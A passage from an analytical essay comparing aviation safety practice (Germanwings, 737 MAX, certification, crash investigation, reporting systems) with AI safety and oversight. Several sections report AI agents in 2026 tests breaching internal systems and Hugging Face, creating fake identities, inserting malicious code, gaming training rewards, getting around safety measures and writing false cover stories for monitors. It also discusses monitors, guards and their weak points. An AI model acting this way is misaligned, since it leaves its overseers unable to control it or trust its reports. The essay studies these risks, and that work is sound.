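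The investigators found no aircraft fault that could have contributed, and the cockpit door worked. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required doors strong enough to resist forced entry. In case the pilots lost consciousness, the designers let crew members outside use an emergency code if nobody in the cockpit responded. But a pilot inside could refuse the request, presumably in case a hijacker had got hold of the code. According to BEA, regulators assumed that the threat would come from outside the cockpit and did not fully consider one from within.

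The flight is a much clearer example than the 737 MAX of people dying even though the parts met their specifications. It also shows how a security measure became a hazard by giving one person complete control over who could intervene.

BEA considered several other door designs, including one that would put a toilet inside the secure area so that pilots would not have to leave it. It recommended none of them because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater risk, and each alternative either weakened security or added cost for little benefit. The European regulator recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought this could help but noted that in earlier crashes pilots had killed themselves despite having a colleague beside them, and that an extra person could bring new risks.

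Most of BEA's recommendations concerned people and institutions on the ground. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash, but nobody told the airline or the authorities. German rules did not make clear when public safety outweighed a patient's privacy. The system relied on pilots to report a decline in their own health, and this pilot probably feared losing his licence if he did. BEA recommended clearer rules for doctors, more support from fellow pilots, and ways to reduce the financial loss for pilots who can no longer fly.

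Aviation safety engineers can analyse a component that turns against the rest of the system, and STAMP, Leveson's accident theory, describes this case quite well as missing feedback. But the remedies rely on facts about pilots that may not hold for AI. Investigators understood why a sick pilot would hide his illness, so they could suggest ways to make disclosure less damaging to pilots. It is much less clear what would make an AI with unwanted aims report them.

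The two-person rule also depends on dangerous pilots being rare and unconnected. If one pilot in 100,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), two pilots picked at random would both be dangerous once in ten billion pairings. Now suppose an AI model has a 1 per cent chance of having dangerous aims, and all its copies share them. With a second copy added, the chance that both are dangerous is still 1 per cent. A differently trained model would be a better second check, but how much better depends on how similar the two models are.

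### Does the risk come "from AI"?

Kroll and colleagues reject much of this discussion. They refuse to treat risk as coming "from AI", as though the technology were a disaster in itself, and they reject questions about hypothetical future inventions. They argue that accidents arise from interactions within particular systems, as safety researchers have found, and that talk of dangerous AI draws attention away from those systems. They think it is a mistake to believe that AI is too new for traditional safety methods. They also think, citing other researchers, that the people most worried about catastrophe have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and don't engage with work from outside their circle.

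They add that surprising behaviour is not new in engineering. On a space shuttle mission in 2008, a crack in a circuit turned one kind of electronic part into another, and the control modules began to read the same sensor differently from one another. They write that unexpected behaviour in a complicated and poorly understood system does not prove that the system has new capabilities.

Much of this is right. An AI agent has access to a company's computers because people there granted it, often under pressure to move quickly. Someone who blames "the AI" may never ask who approved that access. Kroll and colleagues also fairly complain that worry about future AI can draw attention away from harms happening now.

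But the cracked circuit did not behave better when engineers were watching it. If an agent's behaviour depends on whether it is being observed, engineers need different tests, and classifying the behaviour as a surprise doesn't provide them. Kroll and colleagues also suggest that analysts should generally assume that the people running a system are acting in good faith. This is sensible for most accident investigations and guards against hasty blame, but the Germanwings co-pilot was an exception, and a misaligned agent could be another.

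Criticism of the community worried about this danger also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because an insular group can still be right. People can accept the danger and keep the systems view. A disaster would still result from an interaction, because it would take both an agent with unwanted aims and a company that trusts it too much.

### What models had done by late 2026

The word "hypothetical" is also less accurate than it used to be. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced breaches similar to those in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the two announcements came about a week apart, and that both companies paused some evaluations while adding monitoring and other safeguards.

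Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers later discovered that the agents had built their own message board. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

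These cases show that existing models can act on the controls around them, and that fake identities could be one way they act on people. The cases are weaker evidence that the models have lasting aims of their own. The 19 actions took place in hacking tests, where a model trying too hard to succeed may go beyond what it is allowed to do. The actions on real websites that Anthropic reported in October fit the same pattern, since the models mostly worked around restrictions while carrying out a task.

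The difference between these explanations may matter less than it seems for the three checks, because an agent that treats a check as an obstacle to its task could also learn to act where the check is weakest. Training could even select for this behavior. If developers reward a model whenever its work passes the checks, they will reinforce honest work along with anything harmful that the checks tend to miss.

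In August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treats his statement as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but a model can also outpace its safeguards simply by becoming more capable. Anthropic said in the same month that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its latest report were followed. OpenAI has since released Astra models.

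The most worrying account, from November, is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

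Two of the details bear on whether a component can undermine its controls. The sources said that more capable models were getting better at gaming the rewards used in training, sometimes by going around safety measures. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Developers read this reasoning to see what a model is doing, much as pilots read their instruments. Unlike a broken instrument, a model that writes a cover story is tailoring what it shows to the people reading it.

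Mills relies on anonymous sources and gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often any of this happened or under what conditions. Alarmed employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen is a lot of sources, they were close to the models, and the companies don't deny the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

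One proposal inside the companies is to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from customers who might misuse them, but it would leave the models working close to their own controls. Anthropic already does this to some extent. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release an experimental model called Model 2 but used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Grounding an airliner keeps it from crashing, but a model kept inside the company can still write the company's code. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security work.

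## Specifying, testing and certifying AI compared with aircraft

A company that delays an AI model to make it safer must eventually decide that the model is ready. Aircraft engineers routinely make this kind of decision about parts, but with much more information. They know what a part has to do and in what conditions, and they understand how it works well enough to predict its behaviour. They test it to check these predictions, and regulators then approve it as part of a particular aircraft.

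Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, argues that nobody can yet do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could do the work of the most capable people without supervision. He was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought AI safety researchers were foolish to reject other fields' safety practices and wanted them to write a specification hundreds of pages long. Before working on AI safety, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, but he did not do that work himself and says he isn't really an expert on it.

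### Writing down the task

A bridge designer knows that the bridge must stay up and must not sway more than a set amount under a given load and wind. Byrnes asks what the equivalent specification would be for an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AI would be valuable because it could work out things its owners had not thought of, so they could not list the right actions in advance.

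This argument applies much less to AI with a narrower job. A hospital can describe fairly well what a medication assistant should do. AI companies also write long documents about how their chatbots should behave, for example when someone asks for medical advice or help with a bioweapon. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that these documents grow as the models become more capable, and another thinks current language models are relatively easy to align this way. Byrnes expects the autonomous AI he is writing about to be a different kind of program.

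Aviation also relies on one component that nobody can fully specify, the pilot. The captain of US Airways 1549 chose to land on the Hudson River, a choice no manual prescribed. Airlines trust pilots because of their training, licences and regular checks, and because people have long experience of how other people behave. So a component can be trustworthy without a complete list of correct actions. But people know far less about what goals an AI might have, or how it might fail, than they do about pilots.

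Byrnes similarly suggests that a specification for AGI would describe its motives or disposition instead of its actions, though he admits he doesn't know how to write one or test an AI against it.

### Specifying what must not happen

Another commenter replied that engineers don't have to specify everything a system does and can instead list losses and hazards, as analysts do in Leveson's STPA. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, they should treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent. This makes the specification much shorter. A hospital can require that no patient receives a drug they are allergic to without describing every good prescription.

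Even a short list of forbidden states is hard to write for a machine that follows it literally. A systems safety engineer who works on robots and autonomous vehicles wrote in 2026 that much of the job is asking how a machine would fail if it applied each instruction in the narrowest or most inconvenient way. The engineer sees the same problem in AI models that find unintended ways to earn rewards in training. Because nobody can list everything that might happen, the engineer thinks better rules are not enough. People also have to limit where the machine operates, add several layers of control, and let outsiders challenge the design, in the engineer's view.

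Byrnes had already considered prohibitions in his post and thinks they have the same problem. If an AI obeys only the letter of a list, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably does either.

The second half of this answer seems hasty. People with good intentions often disagree about what is bad, so a well-meaning AI could use a long list to determine whose judgement to follow. Some prohibitions also don't depend on the AI's obedience. For example, pharmacy software can block any dose above a fixed limit, whatever the assistant drafts.

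That works only if a simple device can recognise the forbidden state. Such a device can detect an overdose, but it can't determine whether a business plan will mislead investors. The commenter's reply is therefore stronger for AI with a narrow job than for an AI that runs a company, which is the case Byrnes was writing about.

### Tests and the conditions of use

Engineers building a spacecraft part shake it, heat it, cool it and expose it to radiation. Byrnes explains that they compare the measurements with what they predicted from their model of the part. If the two don't match, the engineers know they have misunderstood something, even if the part survived. AI developers can measure an AI model's behaviour in great detail, but they have no comparable theory for predicting it from the model's weights. When a model scores well, they may therefore be unsure why it did and whether it will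 do well elsewhere.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets a stricter standard by counting a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it through invalid reasoning. This rule would be odd for an engine, which only has to produce thrust, but it makes more sense for AI because invalid reasoning that gives the right answer in a test may give a wrong one later.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between test conditions and conditions of use. Byrnes gives the example of a car that works 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but fails at high speed in cold rain. He thinks language models can be very reliable in a particular situation without being robust to unusual ones. As evidence, he says that users could still trick every model into breaking its rules, despite years of work on the problem.

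For a very capable AI, some shift between testing and use is unavoidable, because a safe test has to keep the AI from doing serious damage, whereas in use it might have the power to do so. Byrnes disagrees with people who expect this problem to shrink if AI improves gradually, with each new model only slightly more powerful than the last. He compares this to testing whether a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, even though the weaker tests would not show what the full-sized weapon would do.

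His comparison leaves out the possibility that problems will appear in a mild form first. The unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 did little damage, as far as is known, and both companies added safeguards afterwards. Such warnings are useful, but developers can't count on getting them if a model behaves well until it has a better opportunity to misbehave.

Byrnes also worries that people may get no second try if an AI gains power that nobody can take back. The Parker Solar Probe's engineers faced a smaller version of this problem, because they could not test their instrument in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, and it worked the first time. His standard is therefore closer to the early missile engineers' than to that of airliner manufacturers, who learned a lot from crashes. He regards the methods of high-reliability engineering as the bare minimum for AGI. He can't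 say how to apply them, and he objects to companies racing to build AGI anyway.

### One failure in a billion hours

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2025), gives fewer than one per billion hours as a typical target for the most serious failures. This means engineers should not expect such a failure over the combined lifetime of all aircraft of one type. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each flew 60,000 hours would total 300 million hours, and at exactly the target rate it would have 0.3 failures on average.

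A single unit running day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Even a billion hours without a failure would be weak evidence that the unit met the target. If a failure is equally likely in any hour, a unit that failed twice as often as the target allows would still have a 14 per cent chance (e^−2) of running that long without one.

Testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the target, because a system failing at exactly the target rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance (e^−3) of running that long without one. That would take one unit 342,000 years, or a thousand units 342 years.

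AI developers have an advantage here because they can run many copies of a model at high speed. At 10 million test tasks a day (again an invented figure), they could complete three billion in 300 days. But they would have to recognise a failure among three billion results, and they could not change the model during that time.

The test tasks would also have to match the real ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a railway system that detects people on the tracks 99.9999 per cent of the time. That figure holds only in the environment the testers expected.

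Suppose an AI fails at one in a billion tasks of the kind its developers tested. In real use, one task in 10,000 is of a different kind, and the AI fails at one in 1,000 of those. Its overall failure rate is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the rate on the tested kind. Another three billion tests of the original kind would not reveal the higher rate.

Errors also add up quickly when a system works continuously. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), a program that examined ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997 per cent of the time to meet even aviation's lowest safety level, which allows one failure per thousand hours. The best-known image classifiers of the time were wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. The comparison is old. It is also rather harsh, because a vehicle's cameras record the same object many times, and one mistake need not matter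 if the software keeps its earlier records. Uber's software did not keep them in the Tempe crash.

### What aviation relies on instead

Since testing alone can't establish such low failure rates, aircraft engineers rely on a long process of specifying, analysing and checking. Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into eight steps. Most are difficult for a general-purpose AI model, for two different reasons:

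| Step | Example for an autopilot | Difficulty for a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the surroundings | The airplane, weather, crew and sensors | They depend on the application |
| State what the system must do | Keep the altitude within a set range | It depends on the application |
| Look for hazards | The nose drops without a command | They depend on the application |
| Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | They depend on the application |
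| Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Add requirements for any new hazards a remedy creates | It depends on the application |
| Specify how the system works | Engineers write the design | Training produces the behaviour |
| Build it and verify it | Engineers review, analyse and test the code | Nobody can fully explain the weights |
| Argue that all this is enough | A regulator decides whether the aircraft may fly | The argument inherits the gaps above |

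Zietsman explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) that the standard DO-178C requires engineers working on the most critical aircraft software to trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts as a fault, even if it works. The standard has five levels, which require more evidence as the consequences of a failure get worse. This is why it mattered so much that Boeing rated a failure of MCAS as only "Major".

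The FAA certifies engines and propellers separately, but it approves software only as part of a specific airplane, for a specific function.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not deal with a hazard, and they give MCAS's dependence on one sensor as an extreme example. If they are right, aviation has largely solved the problem of making software meet its specification but still finds it hard to decide what to specify, whereas AI developers have both problems.

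Where possible, engineers also prefer a design that rules out an accident to a calculation that the accident is unlikely. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb, because its core does not contain enough of the right material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than one that the core could explode but almost certainly won't.

### How close AI developers come

AI evaluators depend heavily on testing models from the outside, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give "very low confidence". They argue that developers can't simply do more of the same, because critical systems need different methods from everyday systems.

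They recommend putting a guard around any component that engineers can't verify. A guard is a simpler device that checks the component's behaviour while it runs, and engineers can verify the guard much more thoroughly. Operators can protect a nuclear reactor by monitoring a few pressures, temperatures and flows, without following everything in its core. Guards suit tasks in which checking an answer is easier than producing it.

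In the hospital, a guard might compare each drafted dose with a limit based on the patient's kidney function. It would catch many of the assistant's mistakes. But even a verified guard would have approved the dangerous dose in the earlier example if it had used the same out-of-date test result.

None of the company or national safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined mentioned guards or other independent components of this kind. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They make a partial exception for "guaranteed safe" AI, a research programme that would combine a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier, but by their count it covers only three of the eight steps.

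Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism is less accurate now than when they made it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers monitoring and access restrictions, and it resembles the last of the eight steps because it presents an argument that outsiders can challenge. But if the monitor is a language model, nobody can verify it the way they want engineers to verify a guard. Anthropic has begun writing the final argument before anyone knows how to do some of the steps that should support it.

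### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation regulators face the same problem on a smaller scale. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed while the aircraft is in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A manufacturer can check learned AI before installing it but must repeat the safety assurance for each new version. The FAA treats the safety of learning AI as a research topic.

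Even fixed AI doesn't fit the usual process. The FAA says the links between requirements and design "are broken", because a designer can't derive thousands of network weights from a statement of what the aircraft should do. It expects its general rules to be adequate, since they require only that equipment does its job and doesn't create an unacceptable hazard, but its detailed guidance for software is inadequate. The FAA therefore wants companies to start with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would do little harm.

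The FAA also tells engineers to treat AI as an algorithm, not a person. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", and that describing it as one could obscure the designer's responsibility. This advice is sensible for a program that recognises runways, but it would be harder to follow for the AI that Byrnes describes, whose specification might have to mention its motives.

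The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship with the people using it, from systems that only process information to advanced automation that may operate with little or no human intervention. The 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* notes that the proposal leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

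EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal would not allow AI to keep learning during operations in certified environments, and would at first limit how critical its functions could be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go further. The association says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions. If applied strictly, this standard would probably exclude most large neural networks.

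EASA's rules are unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposal. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how engineers can specify and verify machine learning when the task is narrow. According to Zietsman, engineers start with a large table listing the correct advice for each situation. They can then prove mathematically that a neural network gives the same advice as the table for every possible input. But the table assumes perfect sensors and other aircraft that cooperate. If those assumptions are wrong, the network can match the table exactly and still give dangerous advice.

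### Complete documents for AI systems

Zietsman thinks aviation's completeness rules can't work for AI systems but could work for the documents that govern them. These include an AI agent's standing instructions and company policies on how staff may use the agent. He proposes that each document link its claims to evidence, specify what evidence would be sufficient, and state when it stops being valid. The hospital's instructions for its medication assistant might require staff to review them whenever the developer updates the model or the laboratory changes its schedule.

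He excludes AI systems on the grounds that they are not deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Nondeterminism can't fully explain the problem, because the FAA counts fixed, deterministic networks as learned AI and still finds that their requirements can't be traced. The more basic difficulty is that nobody can explain each weight by pointing to a requirement.

Zietsman tested his idea on 34 governance documents. With five criteria, 37 per cent of the documents scored below half marks. When he added two more criteria, this rose to 94 per cent. Much of the increase came from one of the new criteria, that a document should state when it needs review, on which all 34 scored zero.

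The zero is informative because aviation has strict rules about when people must requalify the tools they use to check software. But Zietsman acknowledges that he designed the scoring method, and AI models did the scoring. He has no data on whether documents with low scores lead to more failures. He also accepts that a complete document can't make an AI follow it. His proposal would mainly help people notice that their instructions are out of date. That might have helped at the hospital, but it would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering its users.

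### Four models in seven weeks

The 737 MAX took about five years to certify, from Boeing's application in January 2012 to approval in March 2017, even though it was a new version of an old design. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) describes a US process with up to eight phases. *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren* (airliners.de) reports that the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, wants faster approvals. It also reports that the FAA is holding back another version of the MAX because of a software problem.

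Google DeepMind released four AI models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

These figures measure slightly different things. One aircraft took five years to get approval, while seven weeks is how long a company took to release several related models, whose development probably overlapped. It is more useful to ask whether safety evidence is still current when people rely on it. If an outside review took ten weeks (an invented figure) and the developer released a model every two weeks, it would have released five newer models by the time the review ended.

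Aviation's standards for AI also take a long time to write. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on machine learning in aircraft since 2019. In August 2025 the two bodies expected to publish the main guidelines in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but Zietsman gives a later target of December. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve AI that shares decisions with people until at least 2035, or AI that people can't override until at least 2050.

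An aviation practice might help AI developers move quickly without starting again for each release. When someone changes a software tool that engineers use in certification, they analyse which earlier evidence still applies and redo the rest, and the applicant has to show that the evidence they keep is still valid. An AI developer could do the same, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in unexpected places, so it would be hard to show that any earlier result still held.

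Fast updates can also improve safety. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while the MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The FAA sees frequent updates as an opportunity, because data from aircraft in service can reveal problems early. Fast updates help with failures that people notice and can undo, but not with the kind Byrnes fears, after which nobody could issue a correction.

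## Investigators, regulators and company culture

People who want to shift effort from AI models to institutions can cite commercial aviation. Flying became much safer over the decades in which investigators, regulators and airlines built a shared system for learning from failures. If that system caused much of the improvement, AI may need a similar one more than another year of work on models.

### Learning from crashes and near misses

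On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass on safety warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although crimes and accidents are excluded. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because people choose what to report, the reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

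Crash investigators also work separately from the people who assign blame. Under the international rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, the NTSB can demand documents and testimony and publishes its findings, but lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Manufacturers and airlines take part because they know the equipment, but the NTSB runs the investigation and writes the conclusions. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department and the FAA, which is part of the department.

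Unlike the NTSB, the FAA can ground a whole type of aircraft, and pilots, mechanics and airlines need its permission to work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. It had let the MAX fleet keep flying after the first MAX crash in 2018.

Even this system can collect a warning and fail to act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB later found that, in a little over three years before the collision, airliners and helicopters near that airport had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Investigators can recommend changes but can't impose them. In July 2026 the NTSB's chair was still urging Congress to end a months-long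 standoff over competing safety measures, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*.

### How much did the institutions achieve?

In 2024, Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated the passenger death rate on commercial flights worldwide. It fell from one death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, so flying had become about 39 times safer.

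Technology also improved over the same period, as engines became more reliable, simulators let pilots practise emergencies, and new equipment warned them about terrain and other aircraft. These improvements are hard to separate from the work of institutions. For example, an engineer invented the ground proximity warning system, but American airlines fitted it across their fleets because the FAA required it after the TWA crash.

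Comparing countries helps a little, because airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–22 the risk of death per boarding was about 36 times higher in the worst group than in the best, a gap almost as large as fifty years of worldwide progress. Older aircraft, poorer airports and more difficult terrain account for some of the gap. It also includes the two MAX crashes, which killed passengers of Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines although much of the fault lay with Boeing and the FAA. Institutions probably deserve much of the credit for safer flying, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

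The second case is the US Navy, which, according to Leveson, lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, the Navy set up a strict programme called SUBSAFE to certify that hulls were watertight and that submarines could recover from flooding. It has lost one submarine since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been fully certified. Submarines improved in other ways too, but the drop in losses was unusually abrupt.

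### Air crash investigators for AI

Carl Macrae, who analysed the Uber crash in Tempe, thinks AI needs investigators like those in aviation. In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, Macrae (2021) contrasts "tin kickers", a nickname for the people who pick through aircraft wreckage, with the blade runners of science fiction, who hunt down and destroy rogue androids.

| Blade runners | Tin kickers |
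|---|---|
| Remove the individual or part that misbehaved | Study the whole system, up to the regulator |
| Punish past behaviour | Recommend changes for the future |
| Ask who broke a rule | Ask why the behaviour made sense at the time |
| Work in secret | Involve everyone affected but keep control of the findings |

Macrae sees the blade runners' approach in real responses to AI failures, such as blaming a human operator when a complicated system goes wrong. He argues that aviation has long experience of the alternative. The first independent investigation of an air crash was in 1912, and Britain set up a permanent investigating body three years later.

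Removing the part that misbehaved is sometimes the right response, though. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's flattery by replacing the update with an earlier version of the model, and waiting for a full inquiry would not have helped users. Air crash investigators' refusal to assign blame also suits accidents better than attacks. They hand suspected crimes to the police, and an AI investigator would have to do so much more often, since malicious use was the most common failure in the incidents that Li and colleagues classified.

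AI investigators would have one advantage because developers can keep a complete transcript of what a model did. But Kroll and colleagues point out that software companies automatically record every version of their code while keeping only patchy notes on why they changed what the software was supposed to do. Investigators might therefore quickly learn what an agent did to a website but never find out who decided to give it internet access.

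Investigators would need someone to act on their findings. Macrae reports that Tesla did not even acknowledge the recommendations that federal investigators made after a fatal crash in 2016. Uber promised to build a safety management system for its test cars but gave itself five years to do it.

Congress is considering a bill close to Macrae's proposal (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, November 2026). The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board from 2022, loosely modelled on the NTSB, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese hack of American phone companies. An AI board would need firmer legal protection than the cyber board had.

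### What earlier disasters have in common

Kroll and colleagues argue that many disasters were not freak accidents. People inside the organisations often knew about the danger, but the organisations gave them little reason or power to act. The paper matches the recurring problems with examples from AI:

| Problem | Earlier disaster | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Engineers warned that cold weather made a space shuttle launch more dangerous, but NASA had come to accept damaged seals as normal and launched *Challenger* | A healthcare model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent |
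| Bad incentives | Commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward launches and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Constant rush | Managers at Chernobyl delayed a safety test late into the night so that factories could meet their quotas, and the night shift did not recognise the danger | Developers who see themselves in a race release models quickly and leave little time to fix them |
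| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's own test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, so it changed the assumptions in its model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later | Meta's researchers found that Instagram harmed some teenage girls, and a former employee testified that the company ignored them |

The healthcare model is the most instructive of the AI examples because its developers were explicitly worried about bias and still chose a measure that concealed it. More concern for safety would not have helped them much, but someone who knew how American healthcare spending works might have.

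The table has the same weakness as all lessons drawn from disasters, which is that many rushed organisations never have a disaster. Kroll and colleagues also use the *Scorpion* as an example of rushing, because the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. The example is doubtful because nobody has established why the submarine sank.

They also warn about *symbolic compliance*, in which an organisation adopts the appearance of safety without changing what it does. Their clearest example is that some companies have produced only the minimum paperwork needed to satisfy rules on sexual harassment. In AI, a developer could publish a long description of its training data or run a bias test, then release the model whatever the result. Appointing an official critic can also become symbolic. In experiments on teams, people assigned to play devil's advocate had little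 effect when their colleagues knew they were only playing a part.

Even a well-intentioned reform can have unexpected side effects. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI companies compete on test scores. Keeping the test questions secret brought most scores closer to what users experienced, but moved a few further away. A simulation can suggest side effects to watch for, but it can't show that they would happen in practice.

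Kroll and colleagues' most encouraging example comes from the software industry. Google and other companies give engineers responsibility for keeping services running and agree in advance how much failure is acceptable. If a service must be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has been down that long, the engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Executives can overrule them, but doing so is deliberately awkward and the company has to review the decision afterwards.

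This works partly because the company itself loses money when its service is down. A developer could set a similar budget for unauthorised actions by its agents, but other people would bear much of the harm, so its executives would have less reason to respect the limit.

### What developers must report

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable models. California's, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (*New York RAISE Act*, in the trade publication The Paypers, 2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's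 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Both reporting deadlines are much shorter than the 81 days Anthropic took to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip. But the tip would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, because California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, and model deception that significantly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A threshold this high would exclude most of what pilots report to NASA.

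These reports also go to a government office, while NASA shares pilots' reports with the whole industry. The largest AI developers exchange some information through an association called the Frontier Model Forum, but their employees have nothing like NASA's scheme for reporting their own mistakes. For example, an engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet and noticed before anything happened would have to decide whether to tell a manager.

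After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how the chair of a public research agency could keep that post while working for Anthropic.

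### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, supports the idea. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. It also makes the system safety argument that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use.

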